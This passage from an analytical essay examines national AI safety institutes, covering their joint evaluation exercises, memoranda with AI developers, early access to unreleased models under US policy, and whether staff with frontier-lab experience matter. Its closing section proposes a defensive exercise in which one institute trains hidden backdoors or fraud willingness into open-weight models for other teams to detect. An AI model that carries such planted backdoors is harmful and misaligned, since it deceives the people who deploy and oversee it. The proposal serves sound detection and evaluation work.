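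The lists of contributors also suggest that permanent staff provide continuity between exercises. All seven South Korean and all three French contributors to the second exercise also worked on the third, but only two of Japan's five did, one of them the director. This is weak evidence about turnover, because Satoshi Sekine took part only in the second exercise but was still a deputy director a year later.

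Adan and colleagues also recorded who ran models in each exercise. The lead institutes always ran them, while Canada and Kenya have no recorded runs. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud and phishing, but Singapore ran them and set the scoring rules. An institute in this position can improve a test without being able to repeat it on its own. The records don't show whether Canada and Kenya chose these roles or lacked the means to do more, and some work may be missing from the reports.

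### What developer agreements grant

All the models named in these exercises were already public. An institute normally needs an agreement with the developer to get an unreleased model. Several of the six institutes now have agreements, but these grant much less than access to unreleased models.

Japan's institute signed a memorandum with Anthropic on 29 October 2025. According to the Cabinet Office's summary, they agreed to share information and good practice on evaluating models, develop tools and benchmarks for measuring abilities and risks, and exchange views on future technology. The summary doesn't mention special access, computing power or a right to test models before release. By contrast, the Cabinet Office described the US centre's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic as covering pre-release tests.

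South Korea's institute signed a memorandum with OpenAI on 17 June 2026. OpenAI and the country's science ministry had been cooperating since October 2025, and the memorandum extended that cooperation to AI safety. The institute and OpenAI plan to prepare a global framework for evaluating AI security and exchange technical information for tests that reflect the Korean language and society, according to IANS's *S. Korea 4th country to forge AI security alliance with OpenAI* (2026). The ministry did not announce any access to unreleased models, and the two sides still had to settle the details at a working-level meeting. OpenAI already had agreements with institutes in the US, the UK and Japan.

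The next day the science ministry announced an agreement with Anthropic on AI safety and cybersecurity, after earlier ones with OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as 김 reported. South Korea's institute had only six people to make use of all three agreements.

Its director also plans to work with Scale AI, which supplies data and tests for AI. The company can offer test questions and methods, but it can't give anyone permission to test an unreleased OpenAI model. The third joint exercise used 18 fraud tasks from BrowserART, a set of harmful browser tasks that Scale AI published. For a small team, good test data may at first be more useful than another memorandum.

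These agreements still have some value because engineers on both sides get to know each other, and a developer may later lend a model to people who have given it useful advice. Japan's plan to start by testing the products of companies that have signed memoranda depends on this goodwill. But a developer can decline any inconvenient test until it commits to provide a model by a certain date, give testers enough time, and let them report what they find.

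### Early access in late 2026

Even the UK institute's access to models was less secure than it looked. Several news organisations reported that the Trump administration had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute their models until American authorities had assessed them. In October 2026 the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the UK would keep its early access after working closely with the US government. Japan Today's *UK retains early access to test latest US AI models* reported that the institute had also received Google's most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, which Google had not released because of safety concerns.

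American policy had already affected other countries more directly. In June, Anthropic barred foreign nationals from its most advanced models in response to a US government order (Nam, 2026, *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty*). South Korea announced its own agreement with Anthropic only days later. A Korean evaluator could therefore have had an excellent relationship with the company and still been unable to use those models.

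Some private evaluators have had closer access to the models than most governments. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six people from the nonprofit METR access similar to its employees'. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These evaluators also publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

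None of the six institutes has announced access comparable to METR's. METR's team had six people, and South Korea's institute has the same number of evaluators, so a small team can evidently get such access if the developer wants it there.

### Lab alumni as the missing ingredient

The argument for lab experience is that a test's results depend on the tester's skill. If an agent fails to break into a network, it may lack the ability, or the tester may have given it poor tools or ended the test too soon. In the cybersecurity strand, one agent often stopped long before it reached its token limit, while the other kept going but wasted most of its effort. The researchers also had to read transcripts to look for faulty test computers. Someone who had run such tests at Anthropic for two years would probably spot these problems faster and know what to try next.

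Experienced staff may also help an institute get access to unreleased models. Sharing these models is risky for developers, who have more reason to do it if the testers can keep the models secure and tell the company something new. Personal ties to former colleagues may help too. The UK institute employs former AI lab staff and receives models early. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the BBC that most people he knows in technology would name the UK as the leader in testing AI models.

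It is hard to isolate the effect of the UK's staffing because the country had almost every other advantage as well. Its institute opened early with £100 million, priority access to computing power and a close relationship with the US government. If the UK had hired equally good people from universities and security companies, it might have received the same models.

### Money, computing power, law and US policy

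The dispute over British access is the best evidence that testing depends first on things other than staff skill. The White House reportedly threatened to delay the institute's access to new models, though its staff were as skilled as before. Diplomacy restored that access, which lab experience could not have replaced.

Singapore led or co-led all three joint exercises, although it has no publicly known lab alumni in senior posts. It had a testing platform, researchers who could spend time on the work, and a government that wanted the institute to lead. Canada has at least four lab alumni around its institute, but there is no record that Canada ran models in the exercises. Those alumni were professors and advisers, so the comparison is better evidence of how the two countries organised their staff than of whether lab experience is useful.

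Money and computing power limit what an institute can test, even when a model is public. Someone hired from OpenAI would still have to wait for South Korea's five servers, and hiring such people also takes money. An institute that buys computers first can at least run tests that others have designed.

Legal leverage seems less important so far. The UK institute gets several models even though it can't force anyone to provide them. A law would mainly help countries that developers have less reason to please. Japan's institute is supposed to give technical support for official investigations under Article 16 of its AI law. The planned revision would make foreign companies report on their safety measures, which is a much weaker duty than handing over the model.

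Japan's institute could have examined Gemma 2, which anyone can download, for backdoors without permission from Google, the White House or parliament. It didn't, which suggests that its mandate and lack of technical staff also limited its testing. The first limit on testing open-weight models is therefore staff and computing power, whereas testing unreleased models first requires permission, which increasingly depends on US policy.

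Lab experience probably matters most when a team has only a few weeks to find out what a dangerous model can do. It would be a mistake for Japan or South Korea to wait for people with that experience before testing anything, but a signed memorandum and servers do not guarantee an evaluation as good as Britain's.

### How to tell the explanations apart

The Network could test how much lab experience helps in finding faults in AI models, without needing any developer's permission. One institute would train hidden faults into several copies of an open-weight model, such as a backdoor or a willingness to help with fraud in one language. The other institutes would each get the same computers and two weeks to find them. If teams with lab alumni found many more faults than equally large teams without them, experience would be worth paying for. If all the teams did about equally well, the money would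 be better spent on computers and diplomacy.

A single round with only ten members could easily mislead because one talented hacker might decide the result. The Network could repeat the exercise with new faults and lend former lab staff to different teams each time. The exercise would also need tasks that depend on language and local law, or it would measure only the skills that frontier labs teach.

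Japan offers a slower test of whether an institute needs staff with lab experience. Its institute now has the money to hire specialists, but none of its senior staff are publicly known to have worked at a frontier lab. If frontier labs give it unreleased models by 2028 and it finds serious problems in them, lab experience was less necessary than the British example suggests. If it gets the models and finds little that the UK institute hadn't already found, the case for hiring people with lab experience becomes stronger. If it never gets them, the first thing to look at is what the labs and the US government said when Japan asked.
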